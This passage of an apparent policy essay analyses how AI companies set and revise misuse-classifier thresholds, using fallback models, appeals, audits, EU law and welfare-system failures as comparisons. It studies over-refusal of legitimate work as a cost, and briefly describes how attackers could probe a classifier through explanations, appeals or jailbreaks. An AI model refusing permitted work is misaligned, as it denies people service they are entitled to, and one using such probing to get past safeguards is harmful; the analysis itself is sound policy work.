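*p* > (1 − *f*)*F* / [(1 − *f*)*F* + (1 − *r*)*M*].

The table uses *F* = 1 and *M* = 999, as before.

| What the refused person gets | *f* | *r* | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
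| Student: weaker model, no use to attackers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Professional: weaker model, no use to attackers | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08% |
| Student: weaker model that preserves half the harm | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04% |
| Professional: weaker model that preserves half the harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| Silently weakened answer that misleads the user | −1 | 0 | 0.20% |

A good fallback makes a false refusal less harmful, which justifies a stricter threshold, but only if *f* is larger than *r*. If the fallback preserves the same share of the value and of the harm, the threshold is the same as with no fallback. If it preserves all the harm, as in Anthropic's tests where every weaker model could produce the same exploit, blocking prevents no harm and the company should answer. In the last row, *f* is negative because the user would have been better off with no answer, so a company should be slower to silently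 weaken an answer than to refuse.

The right threshold for a professional is four times as high as the one for a student, even though the request and the harm are the same. Averaging the two groups hides this difference. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 legitimate people who get the fallback are students and 50 are professionals. The average *f* is 0.77, which looks good, and gives a threshold of about 0.023%. If a request has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, answering it has an expected loss of about 0.5, while blocking it has a loss of 0.2 for a student and 0.8 for a professional. The average threshold blocks both, which is right for the student but wrong for the professional.

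Professionals may also lose more than students from a refusal with no fallback. If they lose ten times as much, the 50 professionals bear 68% of the total loss, although they are 5% of the people affected. Their threshold should then be about 0.8%, roughly 40 times the students' threshold.

Published results for Fable 5 fit this pattern. In Vals AI's tests, the fallback correctly answered most of the science exam questions that the classifiers blocked, so *f* must be high for those questions. It should be lower for research. Anthropic says that the Mythos version of the model sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that Opus 5, the current fallback for biology, is less capable at the long tasks that lead to new discoveries.

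A company can find such gaps by giving each profession's blocked tasks to the fallback and asking members of that profession how much of the work it completed. A group with a low *f* needs a better fallback or verified access to the stronger model, because a lower refusal rate for the average user will not help that group.

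## Building appeals that correct errors

A fallback makes a false refusal easier to bear, but it leaves the mistake in place, and the classifier may block the same virologist again the next day. An appeal can correct the mistake. It needs six things:

- notice, so that the person knows about the decision
- a reason, so that they can answer it
- a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision
- a deadline for the review
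- service in the meantime, so that a wrong decision does less damage
- a route from reversals back to the threshold, so that the company stops repeating the mistake

Governments have run benefit programmes without some of these, and later surveys and inquiries documented what happened.

### Cancelled ration cards

Besides introducing fingerprint machines, Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that it considered fake. In March 2017 its chief secretary announced that every card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on April 5. Six months later, the state listed cancelling fake cards among its main achievements. The state's own totals for cards cancelled that year ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze and his co-authors wrote on Ideas for India that the state did not inform the cardholders or explain the decision to them. A family could learn of the cancellation only when it tried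 to collect its grain.

Muralidharan and colleagues later looked for the households behind the cancelled cards. The Wire reported that their sample of 3,901 cards from ten districts included 213 that the state had cancelled, of which 26 were fake. The other 187, about 88%, belonged to real households. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 83 and 92%. Some of these households may have been ineligible, but Drèze and his co-authors expect few were, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

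Santoshi Kumari's family was among those that lost a card. She was 11 when she died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The government blamed malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that the family had lost its card because the card was not linked to Aadhaar.

A letter and a month to reply would have prevented many of these mistakes, since only a real family can show that it exists. Some families would have missed the letter or been unable to read it, so the state would also have needed to send someone to visit those who didn't answer.

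### Disproving an automated finding

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people received a letter, but they had to prove that the government's computer calculation was wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare department compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits had reported with yearly figures from the tax office. It often divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A royal commission published its report on the scheme in 2023.

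Suppose a student earned A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 16. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$8,000 of income over the 16 fortnights on benefits, although every report she made was true. To disprove the debt, she had to find payslips that could be several years old. If she didn't reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the department could use the average and demand repayment.

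A federal judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. Some people had already won appeals, but their wins corrected only their own debts, not the rule that produced them. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged his rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department kept using averaging until November 2019.

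The Dutch childcare benefits affair had different faults. Parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. If a family could not document its full contribution, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, so a parent who lacked proof of a €200 payment might have to repay €10,000. Many parents could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

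The authority also used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications for an official to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official had no information about why the model gave an application a high score. Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment, so judges could not reduce the sum to fit the mistake.

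In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families. The authority had stopped their payments before establishing that they had done anything wrong, then took far too long to decide their objections. The same wrong decisions would have done much less damage if the authority had faced a deadline or kept paying the families during the review. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

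When a company blocks a request, it also asks the user to prove that the request has a legitimate purpose. Some of this burden is unavoidable because only the user knows the purpose. But the company can say what evidence it would accept, and the reviewer should see which passage raised the classifier's score.

### How few people appeal

Most people who could appeal do not. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that people insured through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed.

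The pattern is similar in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of public insurance. KFF found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials at least in part.

These reversal rates don't show what share of all denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Still, out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, insurers reversed about 96 and nobody challenged 883. If only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, nearly as many errors went uncorrected as were corrected on appeal.

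### What reviewers do not see

A company that relies on appeals to find its classifier's mistakes will mostly find those that affect people who complain. Suppose the classifier wrongly refuses 250 requests from drug company researchers and 250 from nursing students who write in a second language. The researchers appeal 20% of their refusals and the students appeal 2%, so reviewers see 50 cases from researchers and 5 from students. Even if the reviewers decide every case correctly, the classifier will seem to have wrongly refused ten times as many requests from researchers as from students.

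The group with fewer false refusals can even file more appeals. With 100 false refusals for researchers and 400 for students, the same appeal rates would produce 20 appeals from researchers and 8 from students. If the company retrained the classifier on the reversals, most of the new examples would come from researchers, who already had fewer false refusals.

Random audits avoid this problem because the company chooses the cases. Suppose the classifier blocked 1,000 requests from each group, including the 250 false refusals. If experts review 200 randomly chosen blocks per group, they should find about 50 false refusals in each group. The company can also use this result to check its appeals process. If students had about 250 false refusals and filed five appeals, they appealed only about 2% of the false refusals, and the company can look for what keeps them from appealing.

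Audits cannot replace appeals. Reviewing 200 of the students' 1,000 blocks may improve next month's classifier, but it doesn't help the roughly 200 wrongly refused students whose cases were not in the sample.

Appeals are also one-sided, since they come from people the classifier refused. A poisoning victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. If only reversed refusals moved the threshold, it would keep getting looser. Auditors should therefore examine answered requests too. Few of these are harmful, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that scored just below the threshold. If 20,000 requests fall in that range and auditors find 3 harmful ones in a random 1,000, the range contains roughly 60 missed harms, although the estimate is very uncertain with so few cases.

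Even users who notice and report a missed harm may get no response. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one report, without saying which. The test, from September 2025, was small, and OpenAI may have acted on reports it did not answer.

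### Appeals at Anthropic and OpenAI

When a chat app refuses a single question, the user usually has only a feedback button. The button can help the company find errors, but it does not oblige anyone to review the decision or reply. Proper appeals exist mainly for people who have lost their whole account.

#### Account bans

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, according to its Transparency Hub.

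| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled while the number of bans rose eightfold. The bans may have become less accurate, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. These counts don't measure the error rates of safety classifiers, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from an unsupported country.

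About 11 million of the bans in 2026 went unchallenged. If 10.6% of those were also wrong, more than a million people lost their accounts by mistake, but the true share is probably much lower. Many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. A small audit would narrow this down. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 unchallenged bans and found 20 mistakes, the estimate would be about 220,000 mistaken bans in total, with a likely range of 140,000 to 340,000.

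Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form. It promises to answer as soon as it can but sets no deadline. People who lose an ordinary account for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, so a banned researcher can at least keep their notes.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* makes weaker promises. The company "may" give users the reasons for a decision and "may reassess" it if they appeal by email or through Support. It does commit to reversing its action when an appeal succeeds, but sets no deadline.

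One incident suggests that companies should also reopen old appeals when they discover a fault, since reviewers who didn't know about it may have upheld decisions it caused. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended many accounts by mistake and later reversed the suspensions in bulk. In a thread on its forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support worker acknowledged the frustration of a user whose appeal might have been decided before that fix. The worker said that accounts still suspended probably needed individual review.

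When developers build software on OpenAI's API, OpenAI can block the identifier a developer has given a user if that user's biology or chemistry requests look suspicious. According to its developer guide, OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A chemistry student whom the classifier misjudges could therefore permanently lose access through that software, even if everyone agreed that the block was wrong.

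#### Failed verification

In the forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being denied verified access by OpenAI, although Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. The researcher passed the identity check by Persona, an outside company, but was then told that OpenAI could not verify the identity or that the account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

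OpenAI's help page now says that people can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Support still cannot override a decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. People who believe the system has blocked clearly defensive work can contact Support, but only if they already have access.

These limits are especially hard to defend when the company made the mistake. OpenAI admits on its help page that it removed some individual users' access because of a technical issue in its verification process. It apologises and tells them to apply again under the current requirements, but doesn't guarantee that they will regain access. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use, and that OpenAI said it could not restore the earlier result. The user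 was left to try to correct the company's error, much as benefit recipients were under Robodebt.

Another applicant, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, asked OpenAI only to compare its stored result with Persona's, in case OpenAI's system had recorded it wrongly. The applicant says several support workers replied that overrides, reasons, retries and appeals were unavailable. These complaints come from people who failed verification, so they can't show how often the system errs. But checking whether the two records match would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and OpenAI could offer this check to everyone.

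Anthropic's process for identity checks is gentler. *Identity verification on Claude* allows several attempts, suggests remedies such as a clearer photo or another document, and provides a form for people who still fail. It sets no deadline either. Passing an identity check does not guarantee a place in a verified-access programme.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) contains nearly everything on the list at the start of this section, although it was written mainly for services such as social media. Three of its articles are relevant here.

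According to *Fair Moderation Process*, a legal commentary by Husovec (2024), Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to explain their decision when they hide or demote a user's content, stop payments, suspend the service in whole or in part, or close an account. The explanation must include the restriction, the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term that the user broke, the ways to challenge the decision and, where relevant, the use of automated tools. The duty does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising, to certain orders from authorities, or where the service has no contact details for the user.

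Article 20 requires online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' content to the public, to run a free complaints system and give users at least six months to complain. Platforms must handle complaints promptly, may not decide them by automation alone, and must reverse decisions that prove wrong. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the system can correct both kinds of error.

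Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform normally pays the fees if it loses. Small companies are largely exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. People who take a dispute that far probably have better cases than average, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a company's review of its own decisions. Compliance is also uneven. KPMG found that the DSA's content moderation duties, especially complaint handling under Article 20,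 drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

#### Whether the law covers a refused question

Users whose accounts are banned have the best claim to protection, since Article 17 expressly mentions suspended and terminated accounts. But the article applies only if the AI service counts as a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT does, because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT that people build. They acknowledge that scholars disagree on whether search engines in general are hosting services.

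A single refused question fits the law poorly. The block doesn't hide anything the user has published, and the missing answer would have come from the model. A user could argue that each refusal suspends part of the service, but that would stretch a rule about suspensions to every unanswered prompt. Articles 20 and 21 fit even less well, because a private chat does not spread anything to the public. They apply more plausibly to a custom version that its maker offers in OpenAI's public catalogue.

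The companies' reports are consistent with this reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers, but says only that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. The independent bodies may have no role yet either. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six social media services and no chatbots.

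On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, minors and public security, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that the risk assessment could still cover chat as a system related to search.

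A European user therefore probably cannot demand reasons for a refused question today. The new duties might still help, because they include independent audits and give approved researchers a right to request data about systemic risks. If regulators accept that wrongful refusals can threaten fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, researchers could compare refusal rates between groups and see errors that affect people who never appeal.

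### Matching the review to the damage

A company could not have people review every refused question. In the earlier example, reviewing 500,000 false refusals a day would take about 5,200 people. If users appealed 3.5% of them, the rate at which banned Claude users appeal, about 180 people could handle the resulting 17,500 appeals a day at five minutes each. Appeals from users whom the classifier rightly blocked would add to the work.

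Husovec partly agrees that users should have stronger procedural rights when a decision is more severe. For one refused question with a good fallback, a button that triggers a second automated check may be enough if auditors sample the results. Someone who loses an account, fails verification or is repeatedly blocked in the same project should get a human reviewer and a date for the answer. During the review, the company can often restrict only the suspicious activity, so a biologist under review for one virology question can still write code.

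### Reasons that don't help attackers

Companies can reasonably object to detailed explanations because attackers read them too. Suppose a prompt contains ten suspicious phrases and one of them triggered the block. Without an explanation, an attacker may have to send up to ten versions, each with a different phrase removed, to find out which it was. If the company named the phrase, the attacker would need only one more attempt, and monitoring would be much less likely to detect it.

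This is an argument only against naming the phrase, so a refusal can still include a reason. If users learn that a request broke the toxicology rules, an attacker still has ten phrases to test, while a toxicologist knows which rule to dispute and which verified-access programme to apply to. The DSA leaves room for such a compromise because it requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", though they must still let the user mount an effective challenge.

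A company could show the person reviewing an appeal the classifier's score, the passage that raised it and the rest of the conversation, but tell the user only the rule and the outcome. An outside auditor with the same access as the reviewer could check a sample of these reviews, so users would not have to rely on the company's own account of their quality. Verified users, who have more to lose from misuse, could receive fuller reasons.

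Attackers might also use appeals to test what the classifier allows. Limiting the number of appeals per account would slow them down, as would collecting reversals for a month before changing the classifier. With that delay, though, people whose work resembles a successful appellant's would face the same block for a few more weeks.

For the most dangerous subjects, a successful appeal does not have to release the answer. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 10 of them attackers, and reviewers release answers to 900 honest people and one attacker. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the appeals do slightly more harm than good. The company could instead clear the warning from the honest person's record, refund any charge for the refused request, and add the case to the classifier's training data, but release the answer only to people with verified access.

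## Introducing a threshold and revising it

Audits and appeals can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but moving it is also risky. In July 2017, Jharkhand tightened its ration system for a second time, which cut off far more people than the fingerprint machines had.

### Cutting the grain supply

Until then, the state had sent every ration shop enough grain each month for all its registered cards. It now subtracted whatever the shop should still have had in stock, according to the fingerprint machines' records. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this "reconciliation". If a shop received 1,000 kg and recorded sales of 900 kg, its next delivery would be 900 kg. A dealer could no longer sell the other 100 kg privately and still get a full delivery.

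The state also applied the rule to past months. A shop with 100 kg of unsold grain on record for each of 11 months owed 1,100 kg, which was more than a full delivery. In the areas that got machines first, the average shop's records showed about a month's supply of unsold grain. Many dealers no longer had this grain, and some told their customers there was nothing to hand out.

The lottery that decided which areas got machines first also affected the size of these debts. When the cuts began, shops in the first group had 11 months of records and shops in the control group had two.

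| | Two months of records | 11 months of records |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of grain the state sent | 19% | 37% |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 22% | 34% |
| Beneficiaries' loss, as a share of what the state used to send | About 4% | About 13% |

The figures differ between versions of the paper. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, who used a 2020 version for their article on Ideas for India, put the fall in the 11-month areas at about 38%. The period measured matters more than the version, since beneficiaries bore 34% of the cut in the first month but 49% over the policy's full four months. Muralidharan and colleagues prefer the first-month figure because the state followed its rule most closely then. In later months, many shops had negative stocks on record, which is impossible and suggests that enforcement had become lax.

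In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people in the 11-month areas received no rations. Dealers and beneficiaries complained, and the state suspended the policy after four months. It did not try again until August 2018.

#### Whether a clean start would have worked

The two teams disagree about what caused the harm. Muralidharan and colleagues mainly blame the old debts. Using the differences in debt that the lottery had created, they estimate that if every shop had started with no debt, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, and beneficiaries would have suffered no significant loss. They also argue that the cuts reduced theft. Deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, to which the state did not apply the rule, did not fall similarly. Even before the cuts began, the bribe that dealers in the 11-month areas expected for a shop licence was 72% lower than the bribe dealers elsewhere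 expected, presumably because they expected to steal less.

Drèze and his co-authors call the clean-start estimate "very speculative". They think the state recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier, but harmed cardholders in doing so and did not reduce theft for long. They also describe a harm that could occur even without old debts. Before the cuts, a dealer might give rice to a widow whose fingerprints did not scan, because he lost nothing by it. Afterwards, the state deducted every kilogram without a matching fingerprint from his next delivery, so he had a reason to send her away.

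The table partly supports Muralidharan and colleagues, because beneficiaries lost much less where the debts were smaller. But no shop started from zero, so their estimate is for an untried policy. The state could have tested it in a few sub-districts before applying any version to all of Jharkhand.

AI companies can make a similar mistake with account records. Suppose a company starts suspending accounts with more than 20 blocked requests in a year, and counts blocks from when its classifier stopped nearly all biology questions. On the first day, it would suspend thousands of biologists for requests that the current classifier might allow. It should count only blocks made after it announces the rule, or run the old requests through the current classifier first.

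### Six months of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in 2026, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser.

| Date | Change | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with most biology and chemistry blocked and a wide safety margin in cybersecurity | Many harmless requests go to a weaker model |
| June 12 | Suspension after a US government order | Nobody can use the model |
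| July 1 | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks during routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Release of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code |
| November 30 | Disclosure of a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Newer models arrive later |

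Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer relied on them because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. As an example of that improvement, it described a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapies. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The company notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict here, so the test is more a warning sign than a measure of the danger.

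The June suspension was a much blunter restriction than any threshold. The government's order barred foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone for 19 days. A company that can't tell its users apart in an emergency has to treat them all like the riskiest ones, which is a reason to set up verification in advance.

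The model returned with the wide cybersecurity margin it had at launch and a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in response to the Amazon report.

#### Rewriting the biology rules

The August revision began with the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. According to Anthropic, staff spent several weeks rewriting it to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

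Giving the classifier new examples can lower its score for a patient's question about a blood test without changing its score for a virologist's question. Moving the threshold can't treat the two questions differently in this way, because it changes the cutoff for both.

Anthropic's August announcement gave no figure for missed harms, and a drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether they increased. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150, an 85% drop. If the new classifier still catches all 20 harmful requests, false refusals fall from 980 to 130. If it catches only ten, false refusals fall to 140 and ten more harmful requests get through.

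Anthropic could have published the percentage of harmful requests that each version caught from a fixed, secret set. That figure would be of little use to attackers, and the company had already released a comparable result for cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that an outside partner had found no case of Fable 5 complying with a harmful single-message cybersecurity request, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques.

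#### A wider margin with fewer false refusals

Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again, but it still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. This is possible if the new classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately. Anthropic also began allowing any Fable 5.1 user to ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which removes a large class of blocks regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

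Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with the September release. This figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a further cut, because the system card describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. A second 85% cut would have left only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks.

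### Launching broad or waiting

In June, Anthropic released a model whose classifiers were too broad, and later narrowed them. In November, it paused general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". He explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

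The best argument for launching with a broad classifier, already given for Fable 5, is that delaying the release would deny the model to everyone, not just biologists. Early release also produces evidence, because real users ask questions that no test set contains. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. A company that starts with a strict threshold can correct it later, but it cannot take back a dangerous answer.

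False refusals alone are therefore a weak reason to wait. They are a stronger reason when the new model replaces something people already use. If a company switches a hospital's software from an old model that answers toxicology questions to a new one that blocks them, the hospital loses a service it had. Programmers who used Fable 5 in June had a similar problem in July, when tasks that had worked began to trigger the new classifier. A company can avoid most of this disruption by keeping the old model available until the new classifier is ready.

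The stronger case for waiting is that a broad classifier may still be easy to get around. A wide margin helps against an attacker who slips slightly past the boundary, but a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, would defeat a broad classifier as well as a narrow one. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. If testers had found one, a broader classifier would have blocked more biology students without making the release safe.

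The June and November decisions are therefore compatible. A company can launch with a classifier that is robust but too broad, but should hold the model back if the classifier is not robust. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. A company that pauses because its classifier is not robust should say what test result it is waiting for, so that outsiders can judge whether the pause has lasted too long or ended too early.

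Launching with broad safeguards also weakens a company's incentive to narrow them. A company that holds back a model earns nothing from it, so it has a strong reason to finish the classifier. Once the model is on sale, most of the revenue arrives whether or not virologists can use it. Anthropic wrote in June that it hoped to narrow its safeguards "as soon as possible", but gave no date. It revised the biology classifier within two months, but the new version still blocked professional research.

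### Why thresholds drift towards strictness

A missed harm can lead to a news story with a named victim or to a government order. The Amazon report led to export controls three days after Fable 5's launch. After a false refusal, the user usually just closes the window. An employee who approves a looser threshold may be held responsible for an attack, but whoever approved the old threshold is unlikely to be questioned when a graduate student gives up on an experiment.

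Small increases in the false refusal rate can add up. Suppose a company starts with a rate of 0.05% and tightens its classifier once a month in response to an incident, raising the rate by 0.02 percentage points each time. After a year, the rate is 0.29%, nearly six times the original. Each change may have been a reasonable response to its incident, but nobody decided that 0.29% was acceptable.

Companies also face pressure to reduce false refusals, because customers pay for answers. Fable 5's biology blocks became conspicuous enough to embarrass Anthropic. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described them as a running joke and reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Anthropic loosened its safeguards in August and again in September. This suggests that companies correct false refusals when enough customers notice them. People in small professions have less influence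 over these decisions, and people who would have used the model but never signed up have none.

### What American states pay for

Financial incentives can produce the same drift in welfare. In SNAP food assistance, the federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies. Reviewers check a sample of households that receive benefits and add overpayments and underpayments to calculate each state's payment error rate. In fiscal year 2024, the national rate was 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments.

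A wrongly denied household receives no payment, so this rate excludes it. If a family is entitled to $300 a month and a caseworker pays it $200, that counts as a $100 payment error by the state, but wrongly turning the family away counts as zero.

The government measures wrongful denials separately, in the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers check a sample of denied, suspended and terminated cases for wrong decisions and for procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice. The rate counts both, so a high rate does not mean that the same share of these households was eligible. States could earn federal bonuses for doing well on this measure until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018.

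Payment errors, by contrast, cost states money. A state whose rate is well above the national average for two years in a row can owe a penalty. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, errors can cost states more, because from fiscal year 2028 states must pay a share of the benefits that depends on their payment error rate. Some states with very high rates get more time before this applies.

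| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

In a hypothetical state, 100,000 households each receive $3,000 a year in benefits. Errors amount to 5% of benefits for the 90,000 households with steady incomes and 40% for the 10,000 whose incomes change often. The overall error rate is 8.5%, so the state pays 10% of the cost of benefits, or $30 million. It then demands more paperwork from households with irregular incomes, and 2,000 of them drop out even though they are eligible. Although the state has not corrected any payments, the error rate falls to about 7.9% and its bill falls to $14.7 million, or 5% of the cost.

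The same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from half to three quarters in October 2026. Hiring caseworkers would reduce errors and help eligible people, but it costs states more under this change, so extra paperwork becomes more attractive by comparison.

Some older evidence suggests that states respond this way. In *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* (2003), Kabbani and Wilde found that requiring households to prove their eligibility more often lowered error rates but also reduced participation. Overpayments are a real loss, and states should try to prevent them. The problem arises when one kind of error has financial consequences and the other is only recorded as a statistic.

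An AI company creates the same incentive if it judges its safety team by the number of successful attacks and reports false refusals only in a customer satisfaction report. One remedy is to make one manager responsible for both. Another is to require the manager to meet two limits before a release, one on missed harms and one on false refusals in each group. The two limits need not be equally strict.

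### A worked revision rule

A company can help keep its threshold from drifting by deciding in advance what evidence will lead it to change the threshold. The numbers below are invented, and a company would have to set its own based on how serious the errors are.

Each month, the company measures four things for every group it has chosen, such as clinicians, life scientists, security defenders and speakers of each major language:

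- the false refusal rate, from a random sample that experts have labelled
- the number of requests, so that it notices when people leave
- how much of the blocked work the fallback completed
- the share of harmful test requests caught, counting only those that the main model would answer and that weaker models could not

A company cannot learn everything it needs from its logs. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend phoning beneficiaries to find out quickly whether a reform is hurting them. A company could similarly ask a random sample of blocked users, including those who have since left, what they were trying to do and what happened next.

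The results then trigger changes in either direction.

| Evidence | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A group's false refusal rate is clearly above 1% | Test a better classifier, a looser threshold or verified access | 30 days |
| A group's requests fall by a quarter while other groups' do not | Ask the people who left, and sample the group's recent blocks | 30 days |
| Open models can do a blocked task equally well | Reconsider the block | Checked every three months |
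| The catch rate on serious test requests is clearly below 95% | Retrain or tighten | Immediately |
| An attacker gets serious help that was not available elsewhere | Block the technique with an emergency setting | Same day |

"Clearly" means that the whole 95% range lies on the wrong side of the limit. In the earlier example, 20 false refusals among 1,000 requests from life scientists gave a range of 1.3 to 3.1%, which would require the company to act. With 12 false refusals, the range would be 0.7 to 2.1%, which includes the limit, so the company would collect more data. Without this condition, chance would move the threshold back and forth every month. Small groups need larger samples. Otherwise, the company could use their small numbers as an excuse for never acting.

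#### Testing the change

Suppose the life scientists' rate has triggered a review and the company has trained a new classifier. The company first runs it alongside the old one on all traffic for a week, without letting the new one block anything. The old classifier blocks 1,500 requests and the new one would block 700, including 600 of the same requests. Switching to the new classifier would therefore release 900 requests that the old one blocks and block 100 that it allows.

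Experts need to review only the 1,000 requests on which the classifiers disagree. They find that nine of the 900 released requests and six of the 100 newly blocked ones are harmful. Switching to the new classifier would therefore avoid 891 false refusals and create 94, a net reduction of 797, but would miss three more harmful requests. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed harm is less than about 266 times as bad as a false refusal. A company that had set this ratio at 999 should keep the old classifier, even though the new one blocks less than half as many requests.

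Reviewing a smaller sample would be risky. If the experts had checked 300 of the 900 released requests and found three harmful ones, the plausible total among all 900 would run from about 3 to 26. The new classifier might then miss fewer harmful requests than the old one, or as many as 20 more.

If the new classifier passes, the company tries it on a random 10% of accounts for a month. This can reveal changes in behaviour that the first test cannot, such as whether life scientists return and stop rewording their questions. The company should assign whole accounts rather than single requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend the same question until it reached the looser classifier.

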